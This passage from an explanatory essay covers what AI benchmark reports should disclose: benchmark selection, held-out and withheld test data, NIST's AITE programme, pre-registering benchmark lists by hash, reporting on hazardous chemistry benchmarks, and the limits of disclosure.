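Both documents cover well what a benchmark is for and what it leaves out. Their coverage is weaker for events before publication that only the evaluator knows about. Some of these omissions are natural for Bean and colleagues, because a group that builds one benchmark has no suite to select from, although it does filter tasks.

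The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science goes further by telling evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they run anything. If they adjust prompts or a scoring guide between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. An evaluator who tried ten prompts and reported the best would then have a record of the other nine. However, the guide doesn't cover red teaming, the interpretation of results, or uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do something. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift.

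NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, is voluntary. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026, and the International Network's guide was still citing the draft in July. Judging by the passages that the Princeton University researchers discuss, the draft includes much of the first three disclosures and adds a few others. NIST asks evaluators to define their objectives, choose benchmarks that meet them, and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual tasks alongside averages, and it describes releasing transcripts of what the system did as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want transcripts to be a requirement for meaningful safety evaluation. Their own transcripts showed that customer-service agents most often broke the rules by making wrong charges and refunds, which an accuracy score would have hidden.

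Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice report to the EU's AI Office on their most capable systems. According to the International Network, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results hold outside the test conditions, so a company can hardly demonstrate it without saying what those outside conditions are. Reproducibility helps less with selection, because if a developer runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the best five, other people may still reproduce all five scores exactly.

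Two further formats, STREAM (a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests) and Eval Factsheets (a form for documenting evaluations), each cover part of what an evaluation report needs, according to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's comparison, neither format includes a separate description of each benchmark's construction, origin and limits that every report on the benchmark could share. This shared description could hold the disclosures about sources, sampling and filters, which are the same for every system tested. Each evaluator still has to disclose which benchmarks went unreported and the order of events, because these differ from one evaluation to the next.

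### How much evaluators report now

Reuel and colleagues also collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 AI systems on 635 benchmarks and checked how completely each result was publicly documented.

The record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run, such as the maximum answer length, for 96.5% of the combinations of system, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outside evaluators had reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. These figures cover only how people ran the tasks, not how anyone chose them.

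The same study also found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This may exaggerate how little builders disclose, because software extracted most of the information from papers and online catalogues and may have missed some. Still, it suggests that readers will often have trouble finding a benchmark's documentation.

Outsiders also seldom have a second result to compare. 98.2% of the pairs of system and benchmark had a score from only one organisation. Where several organisations had used the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

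Nobody can measure compliance with the sixth disclosure this way, because an undisclosed benchmark run leaves no public trace. The cards Reuel and colleagues propose have the same limit. Their underlying framework includes registering a design in advance, but the cards include only items likely to appear in published documents and leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems.

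Academic papers do better on some points. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of papers defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, and 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured it. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose that the developer of system A announces "System A scores 72% on software engineering". The university group drew its 200 problems at random from 5,000 public exercises, and the developer has also tested the system on repairs to existing software. It could have written this instead:

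> System A solved 72% of 200 short, self-contained Python problems, with one attempt at each. A university group drew the problems at random from 5,000 public exercises that unit tests can grade, so we would expect system A to solve about 66% to 78% of other exercises from that collection. We ran two programming benchmarks, both chosen before we saw any results. On the second, which tests repairs to existing software, system A succeeded 41% of the time. Neither benchmark covers vague requests or the design of new software. System A may have seen some of the public exercises in training.

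The payroll firm would look first at the 41% and would still test the system on its own backlog. A company that teaches beginners to program might reasonably care more about the 72%. With only the original headline, both would see the same number, and neither could tell whether it applied to them.

The developer would need more than four sentences to describe the harness, the exercises that the group discarded, and who paid for the work. The developer doesn't need to mention weights, since it hasn't averaged the two scores.

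The developer may object that this version puts it at a disadvantage. If a rival announces "74% on software engineering" and nothing else, many customers will compare 74% with 41% and buy the rival's system, even if the more candid developer's system is better. A shared template would reduce this disadvantage, because a blank next to "other benchmarks run" would then look suspicious. Large customers could also ask for the missing information before signing a contract.

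### Describing tasks without publishing them

None of the ten disclosures requires evaluators to publish their tasks, which would let developers train on them. The university group can say that it drew 200 exercises at random from a collection of 5,000 without publishing any of them. But if the group names the collection, a developer can train on all 5,000. The group could avoid this by writing new exercises in the same style, or by giving the name only to someone who can check the claim.

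Another option is to publish some tasks and hold out the rest. ISED recommends comparing a system's scores on the two parts to detect training on the published ones. Suppose that the group publishes 150 problems and holds out 50, and a system solves 80% of the first set and 60% of the second. The gap is 20 points, with a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{150}+\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

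The gap is probably real, but a gap of 10 points could easily have been due to chance. The group must also split the problems at random. If it holds out the hardest ones, even a system with no unfair advantage on the others will show a gap.

A small gap between scores on the published and withheld tasks doesn't prove that a system never trained on the published ones. ISED notes that developers can use published tasks to generate similar training material, which may raise scores on both sets. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of the tasks, though they still disagree about how large.

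In July 2026, NIST launched AITE, a programme that withholds all of its test data. Researchers submit a dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit AI systems, and NIST runs them. NIST (2026) explains that the programme gives every system the same data and scoring, and can use data whose owners want to keep it private. It started with three tests and results from one system. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists the first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video for public safety.

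AITE is a good answer to the problem of training on the test, but it also involves selection. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add to the programme, which is a form of convenience sampling. Developers take part voluntarily, so one that expects a poor result can stay away. NIST plans to publish each system's scores with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. That list doesn't include how the researchers chose the contents of their dataset, and NIST could add this without revealing those contents. According to PYMNTS, NIST warns against assuming that the early results predict performance in all real-world uses.

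### Tasks that are dangerous to describe

Some tests contain instructions that could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. For these, ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they created and checked the dataset, describe its contents in general terms, and perhaps include some invented examples. Under its approach, the public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more, and the developer may need the full details to fix a weakness.

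A recent chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows how much evaluators can disclose under these conditions. Scale AI built it with CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The questions concern chemistry that people could use for good or harm, and Scale holds the data out. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* still reports that the benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, that experts curated them, and that evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. It also reports that the roughly 30 systems tested were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached about 67%. Publishing the number of questions that reviewers rejected, or the names of any AI systems used as filters, would be equally harmless.

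A description of the procedure can still be dangerous if it is too detailed. Suppose that an evaluator divides the making of a toxin into ten steps and publishes the success rate for each. The rates would be very useful to a safety researcher, but a criminal could also use them to learn which steps an AI system can be trusted with. The evaluator could publish the overall result, explain in general terms why it chose the ten steps, and give the breakdown only to a government institute. Readers would then have to rely on the institute to say whether the steps were well chosen.

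### Showing that the choice came first

An evaluator can prove that a list of benchmarks existed before the results without publishing the list in advance. Before testing, it can deposit the list with an outside body or publish a hash of it, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work out the contents from the hash. After the tests, the evaluator publishes the list or shows it to an auditor, and anyone who has the list can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

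A matching code doesn't show that this was the only list. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the gap between them on any one benchmark has a standard deviation of 8 points. An evaluator could publish codes for ten lists of five different benchmarks each, run them all, and reveal only the list most favourable to one system. That system would lead by about 5.5 points on average. The evaluator could also run the tests in secret before depositing anything. An outside body can address the first practice by counting the deposits and publishing the count. To prevent the second, it would have to see the evaluator's records or run the tests itself.

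The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to provide accreditation, funding and independence for AI evaluation, which would be a natural place to deposit these lists. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI already test some AI systems, so the proposal overstates its case when it says that safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the developers or by companies they select. But most published scores come from sources other than these institutes.

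### Reports that nobody reads

A report that contained all ten disclosures for every benchmark in a large suite could run to dozens of pages. Few customers would read it, and evaluators might not want to write it. Reuel and colleagues observe that forms filled in by hand duplicate work and have not been widely adopted, so they collect information automatically where they can, accept incomplete records, and show researchers and policymakers different views of the records.

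They also replace the bare name of a benchmark with a path to the exact result. In their example, the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The path adds only one line, and it stops readers from assuming that the score covers every version of MATH. It doesn't explain why anyone chose that part, so a report still needs the other disclosures.

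The information next to the score matters most to a reader in a hurry, so a reasonable test for including a fact there is whether it would change what many readers do with the score. The developer of system A should put "self-contained problems only" and the 41% beside the 72%, while the names of the unit-testing tools can go in an appendix. ISED advises reporting a range, which also belongs beside the score. If a system answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator would add that the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. This takes only a few words, though it assumes that the 100 questions are a fair sample.

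A note beside the score may not be enough if the chart gives a different impression, as CAISI's chart of DeepSeek V4 did. Showing all nine benchmarks would have worked better than a more careful caption.

### What disclosure can't repair

A report can't correct a poor sample by describing it fully. If the university group admits that it took whatever problems were easiest to find, readers will know not to trust the score as an estimate for programming in general. But they won't know whether the true figure is higher or lower until somebody tests the system on other tasks.

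Evaluators can't disclose gaps they haven't noticed. An honest list of ImageNet's known gaps would have left out whatever made its photographs easier than the ones Recht and colleagues collected later. Reviewers can miss the same gaps, especially if they have the same training and habits as the evaluators.

Disclosure also depends on the developer's honesty when nobody else can check the facts. A developer that ran 20 benchmarks can claim it ran only two. Deposited lists and outside auditors make this harder, but only if the auditors can see which tests the developer ran.

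Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Even if OpenAI had disclosed its funding of FrontierMath from the start, readers would have had to guess how large its advantage was. Epoch AI could have removed the advantage only by testing the systems on problems that none of the developers had seen.
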